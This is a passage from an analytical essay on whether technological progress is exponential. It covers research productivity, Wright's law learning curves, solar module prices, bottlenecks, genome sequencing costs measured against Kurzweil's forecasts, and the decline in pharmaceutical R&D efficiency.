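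The exponent also combines two opposing effects. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a short post on a forum about the study of progress, argues that ideas get harder to find but people get better at finding them, and growth depends on the balance. A φ of 0.8 could come from tools that would give a φ of 1.2 on their own, in a field where easy improvements are running out, or from less helpful tools in a field where easy improvements remain plentiful.

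### Disputes over the measurements

Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, and some critics reject this choice. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, an early comment on their work, accepted that progress was getting harder by this measure but asked "why should that be the benchmark?" For chips, counting the transistors added each year reverses the result, so that research productivity rises instead of falling. The number of transistors added to a chip each year rose about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the number added per unit of research effort rose about 165,000-fold.

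The rise in transistors and the fall in percentages are consistent, since a φ of 0.8 implies both. Percentages are the right measure for testing Kurzweil's thesis, because he claims that percentage growth continues. But "harder to find" is a misleading summary for a field in which each researcher adds more transistors every year.

Measuring research effort by dividing spending by wages also treats a researcher hired in 2014 as equivalent to one hired in 1971. Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2024 that as research expands, it draws in workers who are less suited to it, so the average researcher achieves less even if ideas are no harder to find. In their model this decline in average output is temporary, so projecting it forward would be a mistake. Other economists treat laboratories and equipment as a separate, essential input. If equipment has not kept up with staff, extra researchers will achieve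 less for that reason alone. Both proposals would leave more room for feedback than the headline figures suggest.

The most extensive criticism so far, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), points out that Bloom and colleagues infer a shortage of ideas from slow growth, although growth also depends on regulation and competition, among other things. The inference works only if a given growth in ideas always produces the same growth in output. The paper also objects that the model can fit any data, because researchers can choose a different φ for each industry and period.

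To separate the two steps, Fort and colleagues linked US Census Bureau records of private companies with employees to their patents from 1977 to 2021. They reproduced the familiar pattern of R&D spending tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. This ratio fell only among companies listed on the stock market, which Bloom and colleagues had used in their study of firms. Listed companies' share of patents meanwhile dropped from 63 to 55 per cent.

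Patents also became more responsive to R&D spending. In the late 1970s, a company that raised its R&D by 10 per cent received about 2.6 per cent more patents. By the 2010s, it received about 4.8 per cent more. Counts of influential or unusually original patents also rose relative to spending, and companies whose patents grew faster continued to have faster growth in sales per worker. But the growth that patents did not explain weakened, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may be gaining less from one another's ideas.

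This evidence does not by itself show that a constant research effort can produce exponential growth. For that, patents per dollar, which like transistors per researcher count new ideas per unit of effort, would have to rise in proportion to the stock of ideas. A modest rise is compatible with a φ well below 1. The response of patents to extra spending measures something closer to λ than to φ, and even the later figure means that doubling a company's R&D raises its patents by only about 40 per cent. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that the unpatented ones might matter more for growth and be getting scarcer. Their evidence still weakens the claim that innovation is drying up, and it makes any value of φ that economists calculate from output alone much less certain.

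A 2025 Census Bureau working paper, *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reaches a similar view of American manufacturing with a different measure. It finds that the effect of a given increase in R&D on a manufacturer's productivity grew between 1976 and 2018. The paper attributes disappointing overall productivity growth to new technology becoming obsolete sooner and to stronger technological rivalry. If a company's new process makes a competitor's recent one worthless, both may have done good research, but the industry benefits from only one of the two processes. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay on the dispute in Asterisk magazine, suggests that ideas "might just be harder to sell".

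None of this eliminates the rise in effort behind Moore's law. Transistors per chip measure the technology directly, so the link between patents and sales doesn't matter here. The objections that do apply to chips concern the quality of the researchers, the equipment they used and which spending to count. These might reduce the 18-fold figure, but the rise would disappear only if that figure were 18 times too high.

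### Growth by constant amounts

Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, questions whether growth in whole economies is exponential. He studies total factor productivity (TFP), which grows when output rises by more than increases in labour and capital can explain. If output grows by 3 per cent, and additional machines account for 1 point and additional work for 0.8, TFP growth is the remaining 1.2 points. *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, a response to Philippon, explains that TFP is roughly a technology multiplier that makes labour and capital more productive, but that economists calculate it as a residual instead of measuring it. It therefore also includes changes in regulation and errors in the data.

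Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that TFP rises by constant amounts. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) develop the argument in *Is Growth Additive?*. If American TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 a year. That was 2.5 per cent growth at first. Forty years later TFP had doubled, so the same increase was only 1.25 per cent, and after another twenty years it was 1 per cent. Linear growth therefore accounts for the falling percentage rate that many economists treat as a puzzling slowdown.

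In one test of the idea, an exponential model fitted to the years 1947–1983 predicted far too much growth for 1984–2019, while a linear model fitted to the same years stayed close to the actual path. Forecasts made from successive dates since 1890, each using only the data up to that date, were inconclusive until about 1960 and then increasingly favoured linear growth. The linear model also did better in most of the 23 countries studied, where ten-year forecasts from the exponential model had errors 30 to 60 per cent larger.

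However, growth was linear only between breaks. Philippon finds that the yearly increase itself rose around 1650, 1830 and 1930, and the last of these rises was large. In units of its 1890 level, American TFP grew by about 0.02 a year before the 1930s and by about 0.07 a year by 1950. Neither model could have predicted this change. Over several centuries, these rises in the yearly increase amount to a form of acceleration, and critics of the idea that progress must slow down emphasise this longer record.

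Output per person also looks more exponential than TFP. It has grown by about 2 per cent a year in the United States since 1870. Callum Jones and colleagues reply that companies invest in more capital as technology improves, so output per worker curves upwards even when TFP rises in a straight line. They accept that a process with a weaker upward curve could also fit, and don't claim the linear model is exactly right. In a later version of their paper, they make the more cautious claim that growth in the United States is "conditionally additive", and treat the international data as supporting evidence.

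The main result of Bloom and colleagues would hold even if growth were linear. If TFP has risen by the same amount each year since the 1930s while research effort rose 23-fold, each unit of effort now adds about a twenty-third as much in absolute terms. Callum Jones and colleagues take their results to mean that φ is close to zero for the whole economy. But with φ = 0, constant yearly gains require constant effort, unless additional effort achieves almost nothing. Jones and colleagues note that formal R&D is only a fraction of the work that goes into innovation, so total effort may have grown much less than formal R&D. If total effort did grow 23-fold, φ is probably negative.

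A low φ for the economy and a φ of about 0.8 for chips can both be right. TFP averages over farming, construction, teaching and all other paid work, while chips are one product with unusually strong feedback.

### If effort stops growing

The two explanations overlap, because progress can pay for more research. Better chips bring in more revenue, and chip makers can spend some of it on hiring researchers. Kurzweil described this second feedback loop in 2001 but left it out of his equations. If research budgets grow because chips improve, part of the 18-fold rise results from the technology's success, and treating it as an outside cause understates the feedback.

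This loop relies on a growing budget to hire more researchers, so it is limited by the supply of people in a way that better tools are not. A report on the chances of explosive economic growth by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, describes the same loop in the history of the world economy. For thousands of years, new ideas raised output, which fed more people, who had more ideas, so growth sped up. From about 1880, families in richer countries had fewer children as incomes rose, which broke the loop, and growth in the leading economies has been roughly constant since. The report gives about 75 per cent probability to models in which growing numbers of researchers explain this constant growth. Since the United Nations expects population growth to slow considerably this century, those models imply that growth in income per person will slow too.

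In a 2020 model by the economist Pietro Peretto, constant growth doesn't depend on a growing population. Research has increasing returns, but success attracts new companies, which divide the available research between them. The number of companies adjusts until growth is steady. The Open Philanthropy report cites this as a reason to think that market pressures might keep growth exponential, but describes two of the model's consequences as hard to believe. The number of companies would have to grow faster than the population, and a ban on founding new ones would send output to infinity within a finite time.

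The estimate of φ for chips suggests that research effort would have to keep doubling about every ten years to maintain the old pace. If growth in effort slowed to 1 per cent a year, transistor counts would eventually double only about every 13 years. This would change if AI systems could take over research, since companies can build computers much faster than a country can train scientists.

The slowdown would be gradual. Three years after a complete freeze in effort, a two-year doubling time would have lengthened to about 2.4 years, which a precise count of transistors could reveal. The slowdown would take longer to see in the figures for a whole economy. Callum Jones and colleagues calculate that, with growth of 2 per cent a year and measurement errors of about 1 per cent, roughly ten years of data are needed to tell exponential growth from linear.

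## How costs fall as production grows

Research effort is hard to measure, but Wright's law does without it and links unit cost directly to cumulative production:

*c* = *c*₀ × *x*^(−*b*)

Here *x* is cumulative production as a multiple of its starting level, and *c*₀ is the starting cost. The experience exponent, *b*, determines the learning rate, which is 1 − 2^(−*b*). A typical learning rate is 20 per cent, which makes *b* about 0.32. The rate for solar modules (panels) was higher, at 26 per cent for 1976–2025, according to ITRPV (2026), the solar industry's technology roadmap.

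Wright's law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, so each further cut of the same percentage in cost requires more additional production than the last. With a learning rate of 20 per cent, cumulative production must grow to 8.6 times its original level to halve the cost, and to nearly 1,300 times to cut it to a tenth.

### From production to time

Sahal pointed out in 1979 that this power law turns into an exponential when production grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate *r*, then *x* = e^(*rt*), and Wright's law becomes

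*c* = *c*₀e^(−*brt*)

Cost then falls exponentially with time, at the rate *b* × *r*. If the learning rate is 20 per cent and cumulative production grows by 30 per cent a year, each year's cost is 1.3^(−0.32), or about 0.92, times the previous year's. Cost falls by about 8 per cent a year and halves in a little over eight years.

If a factory makes the same number of units every year, its cost falls more and more slowly. Its cumulative production doubles between year 10 and year 20, so its cost falls by 20 per cent over that decade. The next 20 per cent fall takes 20 years, until year 40. The table sets the cost in year 10 to 100 in both cases.

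| Year | Cumulative production growing 30 per cent a year | Constant annual output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 43 | 80 |
| 30 | 18 | 70 |
| 40 | 8 | 64 |
| 50 | 3 | 60 |

Wright's law is therefore closer to the economists' account of growing effort than to Kurzweil's account of improving tools. To see this, write price-performance as *A* = *c*₀/*c*, which equals *x*^*b*. Its rate of improvement is then

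d*A*/d*t* = *b* × *A*^(1−1/*b*) × d*x*/d*t*

This is the earlier feedback equation, with annual output (d*x*/d*t*) in place of research effort and a feedback exponent of 1 − 1/*b*. For a learning rate of 20 per cent, the exponent is about −2.1, so each gain makes the next one harder, and the percentage improvement stays steady only if output rises. The exponent is positive only if the learning rate is above 50 per cent.

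Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, checked Sahal's result on 51 products. They estimated the trend in cost, the growth of cumulative production and the experience exponent separately, and found that the exponent was usually close to the ratio of the other two. Converted into percentages, their estimates for four of the products are:

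| Product | Yearly fall in cost or price | Yearly growth of cumulative production | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 44% |
| Solar modules | 11% | 37% | 23% |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 43% | 5% |
| Beer | 4% | 16% | 15% |

Over the four decades of solar data, the price fell 11 per cent a year, which reduced it by a factor of about 125. Beer had three times the learning rate of wind turbines, but the two got cheaper at almost the same pace because cumulative production of turbines grew much faster. Transistors had both a high learning rate and very fast growth in production. The cost of beer also fell roughly exponentially, even though beer is not an information technology.

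Cumulative production usually follows a smooth path even when yearly output does not, because each year's output is added to a large existing total. In the solar data, the standard deviation of yearly growth was about 20 percentage points for production and 13 for cumulative production. This smoothness is why Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law tend to give similar forecasts.

### Why learning follows a power law

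It isn't obvious why learning should follow a power law, since workers might learn nearly everything in the first year and then stop improving. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) derives the law from trial and error. In its model, a product consists of components, or steps in a process, each with its own cost. An engineer picks one at random and tries a new version, such as a conveyor belt in place of a forklift. That component and all those that depend on it then get new, random costs. The engineer keeps the change only if the total cost of these components falls.

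The first case is a single component whose possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When its cost is 1/2, half of all trials produce something cheaper, and a successful trial halves the cost on average. At a cost of 1/4, one trial in four succeeds, and at 1/8, one in eight. Each success still halves the cost on average but takes twice as many trials as the last. After *t* trials the average cost is 1/(1 + *t*), which soon approaches a power law with *b* = 1 and a learning rate of 50 per cent.

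Dependence between components slows this down. Suppose that changing one component also changes two others. An improvement then requires the three new costs to add up to less than the old ones, and each time the cost halves, this becomes one-eighth as likely. In general, if each change affects *d* components, cost eventually falls in proportion to *t*^(−1/(γ*d*)), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. With γ = 1 and *d* = 3, the learning rate is about 21 per cent, close to the typical value. The total number of components does not affect the exponent, but a product with more of them takes longer to reach the power law.

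In real designs, some components are more interconnected than others. A component can improve when the engineer picks it or picks another component that affects it, so its progress depends on the smallest cluster through which it can change. The component whose smallest cluster is largest improves most slowly. As the others get cheaper, it comes to account for most of the product's cost, so its rate of improvement determines how fast the total cost falls. In one simulated design, a single component was much more interconnected than the rest, and the total cost stayed flat for long periods between sudden drops. In another, four components were tied for slowest, and the cost fell steadily.

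In the model, cost depends on the number of trials rather than units produced, so it yields Wright's law only if engineers make a fixed number of trials for each unit. That is plausible in a factory but less so in a laboratory. If researchers tested designs by simulation and the number of tests grew exponentially, cost would fall exponentially even if sales stayed flat. The model also assumes that every component's cost can approach zero, which isn't possible for a part that needs an expensive raw material.

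### Does production lower costs?

A straight line on a chart of cost against cumulative production does not prove that production caused the fall in cost. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, a measure of performance for milk, used instead of cost, improved by 2 per cent a year over 78 years, while cumulative production grew by only 0.7 per cent a year. Attributing all of this improvement to experience gives a learning rate of 83 per cent, but it is much more likely that dairy farming improved for other reasons.

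Lower prices can also cause higher production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (2020), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer use a model by the economist William Nordhaus to explain the problem. Suppose that experience has no effect on a product's cost, and that outside progress lowers it by 5 per cent a year. Demand grows by 10 per cent a year for unrelated reasons, and by another 1 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in price. Production then grows by about 15 per cent a year. Dividing 5 by 15 gives an experience exponent of 1/3, so an analyst would report an ordinary learning rate of about 20 per cent.

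If production does lower costs, the response of demand creates a real feedback loop, in which cheaper products sell better and higher sales make them cheaper still. Let sales rise by ε per cent for each 1 per cent fall in price, with nothing else affecting them. Annual output is then proportional to *x*^(*b*ε), so

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*^(*b*ε)

This equation has the same form as the general feedback equation, and growth is exponential only if *b*ε equals 1. For each 1 per cent fall in price, sales would therefore have to rise by about 3.1 per cent with a learning rate of 20 per cent, or by 2.3 per cent with the solar industry's rate of 26 per cent. If buyers respond less than this, production keeps growing exponentially only if something else, such as rising incomes or government support, also raises demand.

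To separate cause from effect, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied American military production in the Second World War. Military needs determined how much the government ordered. In March 1942, the War Production Board put speed of delivery first among its three criteria for placing contracts, and price was not one of them. Production also rose, levelled off and fell within a few years, so experience and time were less closely correlated than usual. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped steeply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car still fell more or less continuously, as Wright's law predicts.

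The researchers assembled three data sets and estimated how much costs fell with experience and how much they fell with time alone.

| Wartime data | Learning rate if time is ignored | Learning rate if time is included | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 60% |
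| Contract prices in seven branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Experience and time therefore mattered about equally. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version, keeps this conclusion. An ordinary experience curve overstated the effect of production in all three cases, most of all for unit costs and contract prices.

The evidence is strongest for labour hours. For contract prices, the effect of experience vanished when Lafond and colleagues let each branch have its own time trend, although the estimates were very imprecise. Labour hours can also fall for reasons other than learning. The researchers cite a study that attributes most of the gain in labour productivity on Liberty ships to additional machinery. These were cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced during the war. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly data on research spending, so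 their measure of experience may include the effects of research. War production also consisted largely of fixed designs, whereas today's industries replace their products every few years.

Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, examined 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly without any commercial production. They attributed the gains to researchers deliberately creating new materials, changing processes and making features smaller. Experience in commercial production cannot explain these gains, though the research may have been funded in the hope of future sales. Because Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved, their study shows that such progress is possible but not how common it is. It also does not show how much these methods contribute once production begins.

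### Solar modules up to 2025

The solar industry had shipped about 3.1 gigawatts of modules by the end of 2003, measured by their peak output. By the end of 2025, according to ITRPV, the total had doubled about ten times, to 3,178 gigawatts. At a learning rate of 26 per cent, ten doublings reduce the price by 95 per cent. The actual price deviated far from the trend line between 2003 and 2012, and again in 2016 and 2018, but the long-run trend continued. A module cost about 9 US cents per watt at the end of 2025.

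In the most recent year, the price rose by about 9 per cent instead of following the trend. Shipments were almost flat, at 706 gigawatts compared with 703 in 2024, but cumulative shipments still grew by 29 per cent, so Wright's law implied a fall in price of about 10 per cent.

These are prices, which can change even when production costs do not. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026) attributes the steep price falls of 2023 and 2024 to overcapacity and intense competition, and the rise in 2025 mainly to reforms of the Chinese energy market that halted the expansion of factories. At the end of 2025, the world's factories could make about 1,460 gigawatts of modules a year, twice what they shipped. PV Tech also reports that the price war had made production unprofitable for many leading Chinese manufacturers. The roadmap's estimate of the learning rate has risen from 24.9 to 26 per cent in two editions,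 and some of that increase probably reflects lower profits rather than cheaper manufacturing.

Installations, unlike shipments, continued to grow in 2025, but more slowly. IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026) reports up to 698 gigawatts of new capacity, 16 per cent more than in 2024, and the European Commission's *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026) gives a similar figure. The trade body SolarPower Europe counts 664 gigawatts, up 12 per cent, compared with growth of 85 per cent in 2023 and 32 per cent in 2024. It expects installations to fall in 2026.

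Sahal's result implies that prices fall more slowly when cumulative production grows more slowly. According to Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report*, cumulative installations grew by about 27 per cent a year from 2014 to 2024, which at the current learning rate implies a fall in price of about 10 per cent a year. If shipments stayed at 706 gigawatts a year, the cumulative total would double in four and a half years and again in another nine. With no change in the learning rate, the implied fall in price would average 6 or 7 per cent a year during the first period and about 3 per cent a year during the second.

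Even rapid expansion cannot double solar capacity many more times. PV Tech cites a scenario for a net-zero energy system that requires about 63 terawatts of solar capacity by 2050. That is more than twenty times the capacity installed by the end of 2025, but fewer than five doublings.

Silver could become the kind of slow component that McNerney and colleagues describe. The most common type of solar cell used about 10 milligrams per watt in 2025. At the June 2026 price, that much silver cost about 2.5 cents, more than a quarter of the price per watt of a finished module at the end of 2025. The industry used about a fifth of the world's silver supply in 2025, so making more modules can raise the price of silver. Manufacturers are responding by using less silver per cell and replacing some of it with copper.

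### Parts that learn at different rates

A solar plant needs land, wiring, permits and construction workers as well as modules. Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, examine how differences between such inputs affect the cost of water electrolysis, which uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The stack, where the water is split, is made in a factory, and its cost could fall as the cost of solar modules has. But most of a project's cost comes from supporting equipment, such as compressors and tanks, and from engineering, permits and construction.

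When a product's parts have different learning rates, its total cost does not follow Wright's law. Suppose the stack makes up 40 per cent of the cost and has a learning rate of 20 per cent, while everything else has a learning rate of 5 per cent. The first doubling of cumulative production lowers the total cost by 11 per cent, the sixth by 8 per cent and the eleventh by 7 per cent. The rate keeps falling towards 5 per cent because the parts with the lower learning rate make up a growing share of the cost. Extending the early trend would therefore overestimate how far costs will fall.

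Even the stack's learning rate is uncertain. Atouife and Jenkins try rates of 15, 20 and 25 per cent, which leave 44, 33 and 24 per cent of the original cost after five doublings of production. The predicted cost also depends on whose production is counted. The two main types of stack, alkaline and proton exchange membrane, use different materials and manufacturing processes. If they share a single learning curve, building only alkaline stacks also lowers the predicted cost of membrane stacks. Chinese and Western manufacturers might also learn separately if trade barriers and limits on the movement of engineers keep them apart, which would make four curves, one for each type of stack in each group.

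For construction and permits, Atouife and Jenkins consider local learning the more natural starting point, because labour markets and regulations differ from place to place. Learning for supporting equipment could be local or global, since a supplier can sell the same standard package around the world. The solar industry has seen both patterns. Germany paid for expensive early modules, and countries that bought later benefited from the lower prices. But permits, installation and other non-equipment costs remain much higher for rooftop systems in the United States than in Germany or Australia, so building more in the rest of the world has not been enough for American installers to catch up.

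## What happens when a slow field adopts a fast-improving technology

American solar installers still pay for permits and labour, whose costs have not fallen as much as the price of modules. Any field can have this problem when a fast-improving machine does only part of its work. Kurzweil and Ismail expect the whole field to improve as fast as the machine once instruments and computers replace work done by hand. Whether it does depends on the work people still have to do.

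### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose a process costs $100. Machines take over $90 of the work, and the cost of that part then halves each period. The remaining $10 of work never gets cheaper.

| Periods | Cost of the machines' work | Cost of the remaining work | Total | Fall in the latest period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 45 | 10 | 55 | 45% |
| 2 | 22.5 | 10 | 32.5 | 41% |
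| 3 | 11.3 | 10 | 21.3 | 35% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 10 | 12.8 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 | 1% |

The total looks much like an exponential for the first two periods, but it can never fall below 10, whereas ten halvings of the whole cost would bring it to about 0.1. If a share *s* of the cost is fixed, the total after *n* periods is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2^*n* of the original, so the cost can never fall by more than a factor of 1/*s*. Computer designers know this limit as Amdahl's law. The fixed work is a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process because it does not speed up when the others do.

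If the remaining work also gets cheaper, the total cost has no floor, but it eventually falls only as fast as the cost of that work. The parts of an electrolysis plant whose costs fall slowly have this effect on the cost of the whole plant.

A field therefore stays on a fast trend only if people keep removing its slow steps. In the example, automating nine-tenths of the fixed work lowers the floor from 10 to 1, which leaves room for about three more halvings before the field needs another redesign. If nobody finds one, the field makes a one-time gain and then slows down, as photography did after the switch from film.

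People can sometimes get around a slow step by using much more of the cheap input, if quantity can make up for whatever is scarce. This worked in genome sequencing but has mostly failed in drug research.

### The Human Genome Project

Kurzweil has often used the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the three billion base pairs (the "letters") of human DNA, to show how sceptics misjudge exponential progress. In a talk, Kurzweil (2007) said that researchers had collected one ten-thousandth of the genome in 1989 and 1 per cent halfway through the project's fifteen-year schedule, when critics thought it had failed. But seven doublings take 1 per cent past 100 per cent, "and that is exactly what happened", he said. He repeated the story in The Christian Science Monitor, adding that the project finished two years early.

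His arithmetic is correct. Going from a ten-thousandth of the genome to 1 per cent takes 6.6 doublings, and so does going from 1 per cent to all of it. On his dates, the first stretch took seven and a half years and the second about five and a half, so the doubling time fell from about 14 months to 10.

However, the doubling was in the amount of DNA that researchers had read, which depends on how much they spend as well as on the price. The US National Human Genome Research Institute's (NHGRI) budget for sequencing centres began in 1996 at $23.3 million and reached $199.3 million in 2002. These figures come from Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, a history of the institute's cost data. The late start helps explain why so little of the genome was finished at the halfway point.

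Planners had budgeted about $1 per finished base pair. From 1996 to 2002, NHGRI gave its centres about $800 million, which at that price would have paid for 27 per cent of the genome. Growth in spending alone could therefore have produced nearly five of the seven doublings. This estimate is rough because the centres also sequenced other species, such as the mouse, and other funders contributed to the human genome. Sequencing also got cheaper, but more slowly than the amount of data grew. In the last two years of the project and the months just after it, the cost halved about every 20 months.

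The project's cost was also hard to predict. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio, participants in a 1985 workshop expected it to cost about $100 million. Three years later, the National Academy of Sciences proposed spending $200 million a year for fifteen years, a total of $3 billion, or thirty times the earlier estimate.

### Sequencing costs since 2001

Kurzweil made a more direct claim about cost in *Reprogramming Biology*, a Scientific American article from around 2006. He said that the price of sequencing had fallen "by half annually", from $10 per base pair in 1990 to under a penny. A fall from $10 to one cent takes about ten halvings, and ten halvings in fifteen or sixteen years is one every 18 or 19 months, which is slower than he claimed. The actual price in January 2006 was about 0.4 cents, which gives one halving every 17 months.

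In his 2024 book, Kurzweil again says that the cost of sequencing a genome has fallen by around half each year, from about $50 million in 2003 to as little as $399 in early 2023. That is about 17 halvings in 20 years, or one every 14 months. Halving every year would have brought the price down to about $48.

NHGRI's own figures run from September 2001 to May 2022 and give the same average of 14 months. But the cost did not fall at that rate in any of the main phases:

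| Period | Cost per genome | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 – October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 5 months |
| October 2011 – April 2015 | $7,743 to $4,211 | 4 years |
| April 2015 – October 2015 | $4,211 to $1,245 | 3 to 4 months |
| October 2015 – May 2022 | $1,245 to a little over $500 | 5 to 6 years |

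More than half of the halvings in cost since 2001 took place in the four years after October 2007. Kurzweil mentions a "brief plateau" from 2016 to 2018, but the cost had already stayed nearly flat from April 2012 ($5,901) to October 2014 ($5,731).

These changes of pace would have made most forecasts badly wrong. In October 2007, someone extending the trend of the previous six years would have predicted a cost of about $1.3 million for October 2011, which is 170 times the actual cost. Someone who then extended the trend of those four years would have predicted a $20 genome by April 2015, when the actual cost was more than 200 times that.

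The cost fell steeply because the centres changed methods. Until 2007 they used Sanger sequencing, which reads fragments of 500 to 600 base pairs. The machines that replaced it read shorter fragments, mostly of 75 to 150 base pairs, but read far more of them at once. Short fragments are harder to piece together, so the centres had to read each part of the genome about 30 times instead of six. But the cost of reading a million base pairs had fallen about 4,400-fold in four years, from $397 to 9 cents, so even with the extra reading, sequencing a genome cost about a nine-hundredth of what it had before.

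The new method also depended on computers to fit the fragments together, and on the finished human genome as a guide to where they belonged. Sequencing had adopted a fast-improving technology, as Kurzweil's account requires. But chips doubled only about twice in those four years, while the cost of sequencing halved almost ten times, so most of the gain must have come from other sources, mainly from reading so many fragments at once. The next sudden drop in cost, in 2015, followed another new generation of sequencing machines.

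These figures omit most of what remains expensive. NHGRI counts labour, chemicals, machines and the first stage of data processing. It leaves out quality control, the development of new technology, and the work of assembling a genome, finding its variants and interpreting them. A doctor who wants to know whether a patient's mutation causes disease needs several of these steps, which a cheaper sequencing machine does not do.

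More recent prices come from people who buy or sell sequencing. *Sequencing Costs*, mathurind's guide for researchers who need biological data, reports that most state-of-the-art machines could sequence a billion base pairs for about $3 in August 2025. At that price, reading a human genome 30 times would cost about $270, not including sample preparation. Complete Genomics, which makes such machines, anticipates a genome for less than $100 in *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024). These prices probably include fewer expenses than NHGRI's figures do. Even so, a $100 genome in 2026 would mean that the cost had halved only about every three years since 2015.

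### Falling productivity in drug research

Drug research adopted many of the same tools but became less efficient. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, a 2012 paper by Jack Scannell and colleagues, measured how many new drugs companies got for each billion dollars they spent on research, after inflation, counting only drugs that the American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had approved. This number had halved about every nine years since 1950, and by 2010 it had fallen a hundredfold. The paper named this trend Eroom's law, a reversal of the name in Moore's law. Each new drug in 2010 took an average of $2.17 billion of research, including the cost of failures, according to *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, a post about the paper on the blog Soft Machines.

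Scannell's OECD essay *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* lists technologies that came into wide use, became orders of magnitude cheaper, or both over the same sixty years: sequencing, computer-aided drug design, methods for finding molecular structures, and automated screening of large numbers of chemicals. Yet companies still brought out only 20 to 30 new drugs a year, so the stock of drugs grew linearly while the research effort behind it rose steeply.

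The count is an imperfect measure because an approval today does not mean the same as one in the 1960s, and because a vaccine that let billions of people return to normal life counts the same as a drug that slightly improves on an older one. These problems make the exact rate uncertain, but they could hardly hide a large improvement. Several financial measures of research productivity have also fallen. The industry's profits were about twice its research spending in the early 1960s and are now lower than its research spending.

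Cheaper tools can fail to make drugs cheaper. Suppose a company spends 20 units of money in the laboratory and 80 on human trials for each candidate drug, and one candidate in ten succeeds. Each successful drug costs 1,000. If computers make the laboratory work free, the cost drops only to 800. If the success rate also falls to one in twenty because the company has moved on to harder diseases, the cost rises to 1,600. But if the company still spends 20 in the laboratory and gets better at choosing candidates, so that one in five succeeds, each successful drug costs only 500.

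Scannell's explanation is that the industry has become worse at choosing which drugs to test on people. Researchers first test a drug on a model of the disease, such as an infected mouse or a dish of tumour cells. A good model ranks candidates in the same order as tests on patients would. Models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure did this well, so researchers found excellent drugs. When the patents on those drugs expired, copies known as generics became available, often at about a tenth of the original price. Generics made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90 per cent. A new antibiotic or antidepressant has to compete with them, which discourages companies from working on diseases with good models. Much of the remaining research is on diseases with poor models, such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers.

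Scannell also thinks the industry gave up some productive methods for good reasons. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors experimented on patients in ways that would horrify people today. This may have helped them find drugs quickly, but better computing would not bring such experiments back.

Increasing the number of measurements helps drug research much less than it helped DNA sequencing. Comparing thirty short readings of the same stretch of DNA can correct errors and show where each fragment belongs. If a mouse model is misleading, testing thirty times as many chemicals on it mostly produces more misleading results. Scannell argues that a model's accuracy usually matters more than the ability to test tens or even hundreds of times as many candidates. Companies have little incentive to build better models, because once a company shows in patients that a mechanism works, its competitors can use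 that knowledge for free. Patents protect new chemicals much better than they protect such knowledge. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials. According to Scannell, nearly everyone involved considers the models used to select them inadequate.

A drug with a promising mechanism can still fail. In his 2007 talk, Kurzweil used Pfizer's torcetrapib, the heart drug mentioned earlier, as an example of how scientists were learning to reprogram biology. The drug blocked a single enzyme, and he said mid-stage trials had found it very effective. According to a footnote in the published talk, Pfizer stopped development in 2006 after too many patients taking the drug died in the final trials. Kurzweil had said that no one could predict the fate of any single drug, only the overall effect of thousands of developments. But his forecast of the overall effect was also wrong. In Scientific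 American, he expected that within 15 years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. That period ended by about 2021, and medicine has not produced gains anywhere near that rate.

### A turn since 2010, and drugs designed with AI

Eroom's law stopped holding around 2010, shortly before it got its name. Approvals have roughly doubled since then. Research productivity has also risen, though Scannell calls the rise modest compared with the earlier decline. He cites a 2020 study by Ringel and colleagues, which found that the average new drug now has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases.

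Cheap genetics probably contributed to this. Many rare diseases result from a fault in a single gene. Researchers can identify patients who share the fault and build a model that predicts fairly well how they will respond to a drug. For these diseases, the fast-improving technology finally sped up the slow step of choosing the right candidate. Common diseases usually depend on many genes and other causes, and genetics has been much less useful for modelling them.

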